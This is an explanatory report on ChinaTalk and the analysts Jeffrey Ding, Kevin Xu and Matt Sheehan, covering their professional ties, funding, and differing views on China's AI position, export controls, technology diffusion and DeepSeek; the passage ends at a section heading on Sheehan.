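# ChinaTalk and other analysts of Chinese AI: Jeffrey Ding, Kevin Xu and Matt Sheehan

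## ChinaTalk, the other writers and how they share work

ChinaTalk is a newsletter, podcast and small research group that covers China, technology and American policy. Jordan Schneider founded it while living in Beijing, and still edits it and hosts its podcast. Artificial intelligence is one of its main subjects, and three other English-language writers also cover AI in China. Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing about AI in his newsletter, ChinAI. Kevin Xu, an investor, writes a newsletter called Interconnected. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. The four have interviewed, quoted and praised one another for years, some much more than others. They do not all measure China's position in AI the same way.

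### From a Beijing podcast to a research group

Schneider gave a short history of ChinaTalk in July 2026, in a podcast interview with Sebastian Mallaby, *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. By 2017 he was tired of his job at Bridgewater, a hedge fund, and applied to every fellowship he could find that might send him to Asia. He was accepted by the Yenching Academy, a master's programme at Peking University. He spent three years in China, started the show there, and has lived in the United States since the Covid pandemic.

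The show began as ChinaEconTalk on another programme's network. *China's Grand AI Ambitions*, an episode of the long-running Chinese affairs podcast Sinica, introduced the show to Sinica's listeners. In it, Schneider interviewed Ding, then a Rhodes scholar. Sinica's host, Kaiser Kuo, edited and produced the episode with Jason MacRonald, so Schneider's connections with both Kuo and Ding go back to the launch.

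ChinaTalk now describes itself as a "hybrid think tank and media outlet" and lists five staff, which fits the "five or so researchers" Schneider mentioned to Mallaby. The other four are Lily Ottinger, the managing editor; Irene Zhang, who writes about AI in China; and two analysts, Aqib Zakaria and Quinn Ennis, who between them cover semiconductors, robotics, supply chains and energy. Outside contributors write much of the rest. The ChinaTalk archive has new pieces for almost every day in early October 2026, including Nick Corvino on why AI safety work in China struggles to get funding and Paddy Stephens on China's answers to the Starlink satellite network.

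Subscriptions, grants and sponsors fund ChinaTalk. It lists Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, among its past funders, along with Coefficient Giving, Emergent Ventures, the think tank CSIS and several others. The Anthropic grant matters because Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that ChinaTalk writes about. Schneider told Mallaby that good, freely available Chinese models could become a serious long-term threat to the American labs' business. ChinaTalk discloses the grant, and the same list includes funders with no such stake. ChinaTalk's claim that its audience includes thousands of senior officials and executives calls for more caution, because it comes from a pitch to advertisers.

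### Ding, Xu and Sheehan

Ding is an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University. He describes ChinAI as a bet that the people who know most about Chinese AI are Chinese people writing in Chinese, so most issues translate or summarise an article, a government document or a long social media post. Ding had reached issue 361 by early June 2026, eight years after the first issues. Everyone gets the same content, and readers who can afford it pay voluntarily, which he calls a "tipping model". Much of the theory behind his view of China comes from his academic work on how technologies spread through an economy.

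Xu founded Interconnected Capital, which he describes as a global technology hedge fund. He worked earlier at the software platform GitHub and, under President Obama, in the White House and the Commerce Department. He writes in English and Chinese for investors, engineers and officials, and paying members of Interconnected get extra posts and a quarterly account of the fund's portfolio. The fund gives him a direct financial interest in his subject. According to ChinaFile, it invests in the "digital picks and shovels" of the AI economy, meaning the suppliers that profit whichever AI company wins. A forecast that AI will need ever more computing power is therefore partly a forecast about the kind of company he buys. Xu does not hide this. When AI Proem, another newsletter on Chinese technology, asked him why a fund manager would give his thinking away, he answered that few ideas are worth keeping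 secret and that execution is what counts.

Sheehan has no comparable investment business. His own site, *About Matt*, describes him as a senior fellow at Carnegie who works on Chinese AI policy and US-China competition, and his Carnegie Endowment profile, *Matt Sheehan*, adds that he co-directs its China AI Initiative. He lived in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a reporter, and then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank. He mostly produces policy research on where China's AI regulations came from, what different ministries want, and whether the state's plans to spread AI will work. He also writes a Substack newsletter.

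### Three meanings of China's "gap"

When one of these writers says China is behind or catching up in AI, the claim may be about models, chips or everyday use, and a conclusion about one may not hold for the others.

Model lag is the time, in months, between a capability appearing in the best American model and in the best Chinese one. Most people think of this lag when a Chinese lab releases something impressive. In a January 2025 ChinaTalk article about the Chinese lab DeepSeek, Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang pointed out that leading American companies keep their strongest systems private, while Chinese firms tend to publish theirs. Comparing public models can therefore make the lag look shorter than it is.

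Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers need to train AI models and run them for users. Schneider prefers this measure for the long run. He told Mallaby that methods and data tend to even out between the two countries, because a lab can copy a rival's techniques, steal the numerical weights that make up a trained model, or pay people to label data. The remaining difference is how much AI each country can run, and serving a model to a large public takes far more compute than training it once. A country could therefore have models nearly as good as its rival's and still be far behind in the amount of AI its firms and citizens can use.

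Heim and Huang reach much the same conclusion by looking at chip export controls, the US rules that limit which AI chips and chipmaking tools may be sold to China. They argue that such rules can hardly stop a single training run but can constrain a whole industry that needs chips every time a user asks a question. They add that the two measures are connected, because labs use existing models to generate training data for the next ones, so a shortage of chips for running models can later slow the improvement of the models themselves.

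Mallaby pointed out to Schneider that some Chinese labs release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. An American cloud company can serve such a model on its own chips, in which case China's chip shortage does little to limit the model's reach abroad.

Diffusion, the measure closest to Ding's work, is the spread of a technology into ordinary use across firms, public bodies and armed forces. It depends partly on compute, and also on whether a factory or hospital has the staff, software and reason to change how it works. Evidence of diffusion is often thin. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, from spring 2026, describes a visit to a Shenzhen company that sells AI toys and wearables. When asked how many AI products she had at home, the head of public relations could name two fluffy toys and a translator. The story is suggestive,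 but one household is weak evidence about use in industry or government, where much of the economic effect would lie.

### Interviews, guest editions and reruns

Guest interviews are the oldest way ChinaTalk and other writers exchange work. Heim, who specialises in compute and export controls, appeared with Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, in early 2023. When Heim returned to discuss newer models, Schneider pointed listeners back to that conversation. Xu is credited as a co-author, with Schneider and Ottinger, of the ChinaTalk post "Cooked?", published on 9 April 2025. ChinaTalk does not normally credit interview guests as authors. When Helen Toner of the research centre CSET came on the show that December, it credited only Schneider and a colleague.

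In a guest edition, ChinaTalk sends its subscribers a piece that somebody else wrote. The January 2025 article by Heim and Huang was both a guest edition and a cross-post, which is a piece republished with credit after appearing in another publication. ChinaTalk took it from Heim's personal blog in the week after DeepSeek's R1 model had drawn worldwide attention. Heim and Huang accepted that DeepSeek's progress was real but thought it too early to call the export controls a failure. Schneider added a short comment, in brackets and initialed, to remind readers that Chinese firms could still rent computing power from Western cloud companies. His own emphasis on compute in 2026 resembles theirs, but he may not have got it from them, since he told Mallaby that he had heard the idea in conversations some five years earlier.

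Other outlets also republish ChinaTalk's work. On 21 November 2025, ChinaTalk published "The Z.ai Playbook", an interview with Zixuan Li of the Chinese lab Z.ai. Li explains, among other things, how his company uses open weights as marketing. Twelve days later The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast for people who build AI systems, ran the interview again as *China's AI Upstarts* (2025), a "special ChinaTalk cross-post". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has a standing arrangement to carry the ChinaTalk podcast and states that it has no editorial control over it. ChinaTalk also carries work from elsewhere, and not all of it is about technology. On 4 October 2026 its archive listed an issue of Cold Window Newsletter on the year's best Chinese short fiction.

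### Who recommends whom

Substack, which hosts ChinaTalk and ChinAI, lets each newsletter recommend others to its readers. In May 2026 ChinaTalk recommended 133 newsletters, and its home page displayed Sheehan's among the first four. The recommendation shows that somebody at ChinaTalk thinks Sheehan is worth reading, but on such a long list it is not evidence that he and ChinaTalk work together.

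There is less evidence of Ding and Xu sharing ChinaTalk's work. The featured links in four issues of Ding's ChinAI from April and May 2026 lead mostly to Chinese articles, with a few to Reuters, *Foreign Affairs* and smaller newsletters, and none to ChinaTalk. That is roughly what one would expect of a newsletter that aims to bring Chinese sources to English readers. The twelve issues Ding published between March and early June 2026 include no cross-posts from anyone. The directory Sidestack shows five newsletters that Xu, who writes Interconnected, recommends. ChinaTalk is not one of them, but the directory may show only part of his list.

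Xu does acknowledge the others. His profile page lists ChinaTalk among the podcasts where he has discussed his newsletter, Interconnected, and reproduces a November 2020 message in which Sheehan called it the best newsletter he had subscribed to that year. In Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), Xu credits Ding's "inimitable" newsletter for the word "ChinAI" in the title.

### SAIL and the trip to the Chinese labs

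The closest business tie among the four is between Schneider and Xu, who both belong to the Substack Artificial Intelligence Library (SAIL), a coalition of newsletters that sells joint subscriptions to companies. An employer pays one invoice, and its staff receive all the member newsletters. SAIL's *AI Subscriptions for Teams* gives prices from $28 per person per month. SAIL's membership page lists nine writers, including Schneider, Xu and Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who writes Interconnects AI (a different publication from Xu's, despite the similar name). Ding and Sheehan are not listed. In an endorsement on the page, Schneider credits SAIL with helping ChinaTalk reach readers who need its analysis for their work.

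SAIL says its members keep full control of what they write. In mid-May 2026 its feed carried posts by both Schneider and Xu, so the coalition shares its members' posts. It is less clear whether members also republish posts from SAIL. At the top of ChinaTalk's page for Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*, an interview about US restrictions on an Anthropic model, are the words "Cross-posted by ChinaTalk" and a quotation signed "SAIL Media". The interview is plainly Schneider's own, but the label doesn't show whether ChinaTalk or SAIL published it first.

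Afra Wang (2026) reports in *Mandate of AI* that SAIL also organised a nine-day visit to Chinese AI labs in four cities at the end of April 2026. Xu and Lambert both went, and China Chatbot thanks Ottinger of ChinaTalk for her help. The group met researchers from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and most of the other leading labs. Several of the best-known English accounts of Chinese AI from that spring therefore draw on many of the same conversations, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. China Chatbot also warns that the labs were doing their best to impress, and cites a *Beijing News* report in which an unnamed source called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

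The travellers disagreed, however, about why most of the young researchers they met had little to say about what AI might do to society. Lambert thought it was mainly because of modesty and a preference for practical work. Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, objected in print that this explanation was "culturally essentialist". In her view, researchers in China know that such questions belong to the state. Xu's explanation in Interconnected is closer to Wang's. He argues that Chinese researchers have no political channel for acting on such worries, and so see little point in spending time on them.

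## Jeffrey Ding and the argument that adoption matters most

Ding and Schneider's first conversation, in the show's launch episode, was about Ding's paper *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. Sinica listed topics including how Chinese technology companies relate to the government's AI targets and what AI might do for the armed forces and the police. The main question was how China compared with other countries in developing AI. By July 2023, Ding was asking whether a country that develops AI can also get the rest of its economy to use it.

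Schneider and Hauser (2023) published that second conversation as *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, where GPT stands for general-purpose technology. The co-host was Teddy Collins, who had worked at the AI lab DeepMind and in the White House science office. ChinaTalk called the paper behind the episode "fire". When Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* came out in 2024, Schneider ran the interview again, wrote that Ding had been "in the China tech newsletter trenches with me practically since Substack existed", and told students, congressional staff and entrepreneurs to work on the book's themes if they wanted to make a difference over several decades.

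### From productivity to power

Ding's argument starts with economic strength, because a state can convert it into most other kinds of power, including military force and prestige. He told Schneider that great powers have tended to rise by sustaining faster growth than their rivals over a long period. Cheap labour and the move from farms to cities can drive growth for a while, as they did in China, but both are fading there. Once they fade, growth depends on productivity, which in turn depends on how well a country adopts new technologies.

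A general-purpose technology can change nearly every industry, while most technologies change only one or a few. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding says such a technology has three features: it keeps improving, it has a very wide range of uses, and it brings benefits only when the industries using it develop innovations of their own. The need for these further innovations explains why the benefits take so long to arrive. Factories once ran all their machines from a central steam engine, through shafts and belts. Electricity raised productivity only after owners had rearranged their factories so that each machine had its own electric drive, and after power stations with steam turbines could supply them. In a *South China Morning Post* interview, reposted on a blog as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding said the delay in the United States was four decades from the first dynamo.

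Ding thinks the speed of adoption depends mainly on ordinary engineers who can make somebody else's invention work in a particular plant or office. A country needs many of them, and it needs links that carry new methods from leading labs to everyone else. Ding, who grew up in Iowa City, told Kuo (2025) in an interview for *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* that leadership comes from strong channels between a country's Silicon Valleys and its Iowa Cities.

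Collins objected that a skilled population and a willingness to redesign workplaces are separate and call for different policies. Ding agreed, but said that vested interests vary by industry and are hard to measure, so he prefers factors he can compare across a whole economy. That is a reasonable choice for a researcher, but it leaves workplace reorganisation, which explains much of how electricity was adopted, largely outside what he measures.

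In the ChinaTalk interview, Ding argues mostly from four historical cases. He says Britain led the first industrial revolution because iron machinery spread gradually through its whole economy. He gives less credit to cotton textiles, the boom industry of the time, and he credits Britain's many competent mechanics more than James Watt. Between 1870 and 1914, Germany was strong in advanced chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain in productivity. American firms had spread manufacturing with interchangeable parts from sewing machines to bicycles and beyond, and land-grant universities trained mechanical engineers all over the country.

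The Soviet Union did very well on the usual measures of science, such as research spending and numbers of PhDs, and it launched Sputnik. But its planned economy could not spread computers widely, and Ding cites a 1969 CIA report on how poorly new technology spread there. Japan reached about 90% of American productivity before it stalled in the 1990s. It had won large shares of the consumer electronics and chip component markets, but it trained too few software engineers, while the United States could also recruit them from abroad.

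All four cases have rival explanations. Ding himself says that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stall, and the Soviet economy had many problems besides a shortage of computers. The history is good evidence that inventing something first doesn't guarantee leadership, but weaker evidence about how much of each outcome came from diffusion.

### China's diffusion deficit and the cloud

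Ding says a rising power has a diffusion deficit when it is good at inventing technologies but poor at spreading them. Such a country is less likely to keep rising than its inventions suggest. To test whether China has a diffusion deficit, he sorted the indicators in global science and technology indexes into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. For example, he counted research spending by a country's top three firms as innovation, and links between universities and companies as diffusion. He told Schneider that China's average rank was almost thirty places lower on diffusion than on innovation, and perhaps more than thirty-five.

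Ding also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, and found about 100 in China and 400 in the United States. He treats having one such researcher as a low bar for decent AI engineering education. The measure is awkward for his purpose, since conference papers come from research and a college could train good engineers without publishing any.

Collins remarked that the result reverses the cliché that China can copy and scale but cannot invent. Ding thought the cliché came from a few striking successes, such as high-speed rail and food delivery apps. Chinese businesses had been much slower to adopt computers and cloud computing (renting computing power and software over the internet).

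The cloud matters to Ding's case because many firms will get their AI through it. He reports that more than 85% of American firms used cloud services in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. Only 5% of small and medium-sized Chinese firms had used cloud hosting in 2013. He blames data rules and internet censorship for cutting small businesses off from foreign services, and says state-owned companies worried about the security of their data. These numbers are old for such a fast-moving subject, but in May 2026 Ding still put China's adoption rate at half the American one, without saying what year that figure was for.

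On 14 April 2025, ChinaTalk published "Why China's Cloud Lags", a primer by JS Tan, an outside contributor who is a doctoral student at MIT and a former software engineer. Tan also finds China far behind, but uses different measures from Ding's. Tan reports that Amazon's cloud business alone earned more than the entire Chinese industry, and that the United States had 51% of the world's data centre capacity against China's 16%. These figures support Ding's conclusion, but they can't verify his rate because they measure the size of suppliers and his rate counts customers.

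Tan explains the causes better. A 2014 McKinsey report found that Chinese firms spent about 2% of their revenue on information technology, half the global average. Labour is cheap, so a manager can hire more people instead of buying software whose benefits are uncertain. China also has few business software companies and few consultants to help firms move to the cloud. Chinese cloud customers therefore buy mostly basic storage and computing, and little of the advanced software that might change how they work. Tan adds that Beijing may not mind, because it treats computing capacity as a strategic resource, like energy, and may care more about having plenty of it than about matching the profits of American cloud companies.

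Cloud adoption may also be a poorer measure of AI use than of earlier software use. In Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China*, people at Chinese companies describe bans on putting private data into any cloud AI system, American or Chinese. Their employers prefer to run AI on their own premises. A firm that does this may not appear in the cloud figures even though it uses AI. Sinocities agrees that Chinese businesses trail far behind American ones in cloud adoption, but some of that gap may reflect where firms run their AI.

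### Where the hosts pressed him

Schneider accepted most of the argument and added to it. He read out a passage by the historian Elting Morison on why ironworkers hesitated to switch to steel, and said that geniuses are "nice but not necessarily essential". He said that America's messy politics often frustrated him but kept the country from betting everything on one technology. Ding agreed that decentralisation helps diffusion, and had twice told a congressional commission that the status quo was a defensible policy.

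Schneider worried that AI might spread fast enough to provoke a political backlash, because the United States already has the national market and the ways of financing new firms that earlier technologies had to wait for. Voters or threatened industries might reject AI, and new laws might leave everyone poorer. Ding replied that sensible regulation could help a technology last, and gave nuclear power as an example of one that accidents had held back. In a June 2026 interview with the bank UBS, he said he had been thinking more about AI accidents since finishing the book, and that one notorious failure could set adoption back by years.

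Collins asked whether software is different, since copying it costs almost nothing and a few companies can deliver it to everyone. Ding conceded that his predictions of a multi-decade wait might be "a bit outdated in a software-based world". He suggested checking this by measuring the time between a technology reaching 1% adoption in an early industry and the median industry reaching 50%. Studies of this kind show that the time has shortened slightly but is still several decades. He also cited a 2018 Census Bureau survey, conducted four years before ChatGPT's release, in which fewer than 3% of American companies had adopted machine learning.

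Schneider and Ding also differed on the effects of exaggerating China's strength. Schneider pointed out that the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds American chipmaking and research, would not have passed without politicians who feared China's rise. Ding understood the tactic but thought that inflated threats make conflict more likely. He wondered whether a weak and stagnant China might be more dangerous than a strong one. Schneider answered that leaders who expect to lose a long contest may gamble on a war, and Ding agreed.

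### ChinAI #360 and Anthropic's timeline

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding argued that American security officials were preparing for a short sprint to AGI when they should prepare for a "diffusion marathon". Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens chip export controls and builds a commanding lead. In the other, China stays close behind and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI. On 26 May, Ding applied his earlier argument to the paper in issue 360 of ChinAI, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), which discusses seven of its assumptions that he considers unfounded. Ding, a regular churchgoer, compares the company's confidence to religious dogma.

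Ding first questions the date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper forecasts it by 2028. Ding says people in AI governance have been telling him since 2017 that AGI is two years away. It is fair to ask why the forecast moved, but a delay of a year or two is much shorter than the decades in his historical cases.

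Ding next disputes Anthropic's claim that a government with a new military AI capability could field it "in weeks, not years". He answers that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday clearing up poor AI output, and they had to redefine their own jobs. He reasons that a whole army would have far more to adjust.

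Cyberattacks are the hardest case for Ding's argument, because a small team can use a new capability without waiting for workers across the economy to retrain. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding grants "some validity" to the claim that Beijing would have had first access to such a model if a Chinese lab had built it, though he doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders. He was more careful about the limits of his theory in September 2023, when he told the Senate intelligence committee that his evidence was mainly about economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security (Ding 2023).

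The case against chip export controls follows from the longer timeline. If AI transforms national power within two or three years, slowing China now is valuable and many of the side effects will come too late to matter. If it takes a decade or more, the controls do less good and more harm, because China has time to build its own advanced chip industry and suppliers have time to reorganise beyond the reach of future controls. Ding adds that tighter controls would hinder cooperation with China on AI safety. In response to the general worry about side effects, Anthropic says that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, and that there is little sign of China challenging the American lead. That is a good answer about the record so far, but it cannot settle what happens over ten or twenty years.

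ChinaTalk had already presented Anthropic's side in *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview recorded in September 2025 and published on 15 October. Schneider spoke with Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, who had coordinated technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council. Chhabra expected "transformative capabilities over the next three years". He saw almost no chance of stopping China from learning to make its own chips, and defended the controls as a way to keep an advantage until it did. He and Ding therefore agree that the case for controls depends on how much that interval matters.

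Chhabra said he and Schneider were in "violent agreement" that people should ask where China would be without the export controls. But Schneider objected that, over twenty years, falling out with important countries such as Japan would probably hurt America more than a mistake in export control policy or a rival's better benchmark score. Schneider had also interviewed Amodei in February 2025, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, partly about how to update the controls after DeepSeek's R1.

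Ding criticises Anthropic in issue 360. He does not mention ChinaTalk or Schneider, so any disagreement between the two men over chips is an inference from separate statements, including Schneider's view that compute is decisive in the long run. Ding complains that many of the people best placed to criticise the paper, including former Biden officials, now work for Anthropic. This description fits Chhabra, though Ding names nobody.

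Ding and Anthropic agree on more than his tone suggests. Anthropic lists domestic adoption as one of four fronts in the competition and rejects the idea that it has a finish line. In Anthropic's second scenario, China gains the advantage with slightly weaker models because Beijing's "AI+" plan spreads them faster. Ding objects to this scenario mainly because he thinks China would spread the models more slowly.

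One reader who admired Ding's book commented beneath the issue that Ding had not taken seriously the prospect of AI speeding up AI research. Ding had raised the possibility and answered it with the OpenAI experiment, but that experiment is about how people reorganise their work and offers little evidence about how fast models improve. Anthropic expects models to do more and more of the work of building their successors. If that happens, Ding's jokes about AGI always being two years away will look misguided. His claim about adoption would hold up better, because a hospital would still have to reorganise its work to use a better model.

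### Whether the deficit is closing

Kuo asked Ding in March 2025 whether China's enthusiasm for open-source AI was closing the deficit. In June 2026 Ding was still confident in the American lead. He told UBS that it would be "very surprising for China to emerge as the leader" in spreading AI through an economy, and that Chinese companies were less willing to pay for language models. He suggested watching who firms hire and how many tokens (the small units of text or other data that a model processes) they use, and ignoring surveys in which 90% of businesses say they are "using AI".

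Fortune (2026) reported in April that China was processing 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, a 1,400-fold increase. A second Fortune (2026) article, published in May, described swift adoption by businesses and the public in almost every field. Ding has to account for this growth, though he warns that token use can be wasteful or recreational. A national total also doesn't show whether small manufacturers are changing how they work.

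Figures for individual users show China behind the United States but catching up quickly. China Innovation Watch reports that China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, up 25 percentage points in a year. The American figure it cites, 54.6%, covers only working-age adults, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) shares Ding's premise that deployment decides power but reaches the opposite conclusion, that China may already be years ahead because the state has pushed AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. A directed economy does large projects of this kind well, and Ding already concedes China's success with high-speed rail. His doubts are about adoption by small and medium-sized firms, where the recent evidence is thinnest.

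The gap could also narrow because America gets worse at spreading technology. Ding told UBS that he was most concerned about restrictions on foreign students and cuts to higher education, since immigrant engineers had helped the United States beat Japan in computing. The Trump administration's AI plan identifies slow adoption as a problem, but in *China vs. USA* Ding compares this to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds out. He says the administration has done far more harm than good to America's ability to spread AI over the coming decades.

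## Kevin Xu on DeepSeek and Matt Sheehan on Chinese policy

While Ding studies whole economies over long periods, Kevin Xu's main contribution to ChinaTalk concerns DeepSeek, a single company with about 150 engineers. Xu was a guest well before DeepSeek became famous, appearing in May 2021 and March 2023 to discuss subjects including TikTok and open-source software. On 3 January 2025 he published an analysis of DeepSeek for paying members of Interconnected, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek's Edge* excerpted it. After DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention later that month, Schneider interviewed Xu for ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, under the line "if you only read one thing, read this interview". "Cooked?" followed in April. Xu was still mentioning the DeepSeek episode to his own readers in January 2026.

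### Why Xu called DeepSeek untypical

Xu's explanation begins with DeepSeek's funding. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, wanted to start an AI lab in 2023 and sought venture capital. Chinese investors turned him down, so he paid for DeepSeek out of the fund's earnings. At most AI companies, researchers who want chips for experiments compete with sales teams who want them to serve customers. DeepSeek was under no pressure to sell anything, so Xu thought its researchers could test a hunch almost immediately.

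DeepSeek also ran its own data centre. High-Flyer had acquired 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its trading before the chip export controls began. Most labs rent from a cloud company, which maintains the machines for them. DeepSeek's engineers had to maintain their own, but they knew their hardware in detail and could get more performance out of it.

In ChinaTalk's excerpt, Xu shows how DeepSeek did this with V3, the model that preceded R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, and stored many of the numbers in an eight-bit format, which uses less memory than the usual 16 or 32 bits but is less precise. Training also requires the chips to exchange partial results constantly, over fast links inside each server and slower links between servers. DeepSeek wrote its own software to balance that traffic so that fewer chips sat idle. Xu says he doesn't follow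 every technical detail. In the same edition, Nathan Lambert usefully countered the excitement about cost by estimating that running DeepSeek for a year cost closer to $500 million, and perhaps over $1 billion, against the $5.5 million that people were quoting for V3.

Xu warned listeners not to read a national pattern into DeepSeek. Commentators were trying to fit the company into Chinese industrial policy, and he thought chipmaking was the wrong comparison. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was trying to do what others already knew how to do, so it made sense to hire Liang Mong-song, who had worked at the leading Taiwanese and Korean chipmakers, and support him with subsidies. Experience was much less useful for building AGI, because nobody knew how to do it.

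The warning was sound, but later events limit how much it explains. In January 2026, Xu wrote in Interconnected's *No Business Model* that DeepSeek's models were no longer the most capable, the cheapest or the most open among open models. By then, Alibaba and other Chinese companies with ordinary commercial pressures had also released strong models. DeepSeek's odd arrangements may explain why it succeeded first, but other Chinese labs evidently didn't need them to build strong models.

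### The comparison with early OpenAI

Schneider told Xu that DeepSeek reminded him of OpenAI before ChatGPT. Both had around 150 people and a founder who thought very long-term, with no clear plan for making money. They also paid well for gifted recruits in their twenties. Schneider cited a headhunter who said DeepSeek passed over anyone with more than eight years' experience. Xu agreed, but added that OpenAI had not hired young people entirely by choice. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had recalled that experienced researchers stayed away around 2016 because working on AGI was embarrassing.

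The comparison led Schneider to ask when DeepSeek would need a rich partner, as OpenAI had needed Microsoft. He imagined a Chinese technology giant offering Liang ten times his computing budget. Xu guessed that DeepSeek could keep its structure for another year or two. He thought it might change sooner if chip export controls were loosened, because DeepSeek would suddenly need money to buy Nvidia chips. In January 2026 Xu called the absence of outside funding DeepSeek's "only enduring advantage". He wrote that as an investor he would love to own a share, but that letting him or anyone else invest would ruin the company for good.

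DeepSeek accepted investors five months later. The Information (2026) reported that DeepSeek had raised $7.4 billion after Anthropic's Mythos model "spooked" the company. Xu's timing was about right, and so was Schneider's feeling that the money would eventually matter, though neither had foreseen the role of a model like Mythos.

It is too early to say whether the money has ruined anything, but the terms seem designed to prevent that. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, most investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They have no votes and cannot exit for five years, which should protect researchers from demands for quick sales, Xu's main concern. China's state-backed AI fund, however, invested directly and has voting rights. In the 2025 interview, Schneider and Xu both worried about official attention. Schneider mentioned golden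 shares (small state holdings with special powers) and compulsory party meetings, and Xu said the state might "do a little too much".

### Open source and national pride

In his ChinaTalk interview, Xu drew on his experience working with open-source programmers in China and elsewhere before he became an investor. He described a generation of Chinese engineers, now around 40, who learned their trade from free Western software. Six or seven years before the interview, many of them began to want the world to use software they had written. They answered strangers' questions and fixed bugs in the middle of the night, and they cared more about having a well-known Silicon Valley company adopt their work than about money. Xu connected this with foreigners' low regard for Chinese engineering. He called the feeling *kaiyuan qinghuai*, roughly a sense of calling about open source.

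National pride fits awkwardly with open-source communities, which divide by programming language and pay little attention to nationality. Schneider noticed in Liang's interviews that he talked in 2023 about giving something to humanity, but by July 2024 was talking more about proving that Chinese engineers could do "hardcore innovation". Xu thought the two motives could coexist, but called the tension between them "very palpable".

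Schneider expected Beijing to restrict what Chinese labs could release once their models became dangerous enough to help someone hack a hospital, for example. Xu replied that official statements had so far been friendly to open source. The industry ministry wanted two or three internationally recognised Chinese open-source projects by 2025, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had promoted open-source AI at the United Nations as help for poorer countries. Xu also thought that Westerners who worried about censored models were overlooking how people use them. When he ran DeepSeek's model on his own laptop, it behaved quite differently from the official chatbot, because much of the censorship was in the online service, though some was in the model.

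In 2026 Xu focused more on restrictions from Washington. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, which Xu wrote with Lambert, argues against a ban for a general audience. Several media outlets declined the piece before it was published. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* describes a subtler risk to Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models. Under its new licence, Moonshot asks American companies to sign commercial agreements. These bring in revenue, but the US government could forbid them much more easily than it could stop people from downloading a file.

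### Xu and Schneider on chip export controls

Xu told Schneider that the chip export controls had "worked reasonably well" and that Chinese labs would have gone much further without them. Many people were arguing at the time that DeepSeek had proved the controls useless. In the edition of ChinaTalk that carried Xu's excerpt, Ritwik Gupta, a doctoral student at Berkeley, argued that clever software had effectively cancelled out controls aimed only at hardware.

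Schneider also supported the controls and had worried that President Trump would trade them away for soybean purchases. Both men regretted the situation. Schneider said if DeepSeek had come from almost any other country, people would simply have been pleased about cheaper AI.

Xu and Schneider disagreed openly about how scarce chips were in China. Xu said that even $100 billion would not let DeepSeek build freely, partly because of the controls. Schneider answered that there was still "lots of compute available", and that local governments and big technology companies held chips a partner could use. Both could be right if China had a fair number of chips in the wrong places, but their statements give different impressions of how much the controls were constraining China.

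They also put the case for the controls differently. Xu called export controls a tactic and said people were confusing them with the strategy behind them, "small yard, high fence", which means guarding a few technologies very strictly. He wondered whether governments could separate military AI from business software and medical research, since nobody would care whether a democracy had found the cure for cancer. He did not say whether he thought the strategy was right.

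Schneider thought there was a "double-digit possibility" that AI would soon produce scientific advances that could bring a dramatic military advantage, and that this was reason enough to take the controls seriously, despite the harm to everyone else. Xu doubted that current models could do much for physical weapons, found cyberattacks more plausible, and worried more about terrorists than about governments. Xu's idea of separating the uses is attractive, but it doesn't help much with chips, because a hospital and an army can use the same chip.

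Xu also argued, in Interconnected's *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (June 2026), that independent Chinese labs copied other companies' models because they were short of good data. Distilling a model means training another one on its outputs. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models in breach of its terms. Xu pointed out that all three are independent, while the labs inside Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi can draw on data from their parent companies' other businesses. On his trip to China he had learned that the country has no equivalent of the American firms that pay programmers and consultants to produce training data. One research team had tried Chinese suppliers and given up on them.

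He concluded that Anthropic was entitled to stop the copying but that doing so would not keep China behind. He expected some labs to be set back temporarily and a Chinese data industry to then grow, since building one is far easier than building advanced chipmaking machines. Some of his evidence comes from the labs, including those accused of copying, and he concedes that labs inside big companies may also have copied without being caught.

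A month later, Schneider took the shortage less seriously, telling Mallaby that China has plenty of people with PhDs who could label data. Neither man was responding to the other. They disagree about whether China has solved the problem yet, but both think it can.

### Sheehan on research ties and how rules begin

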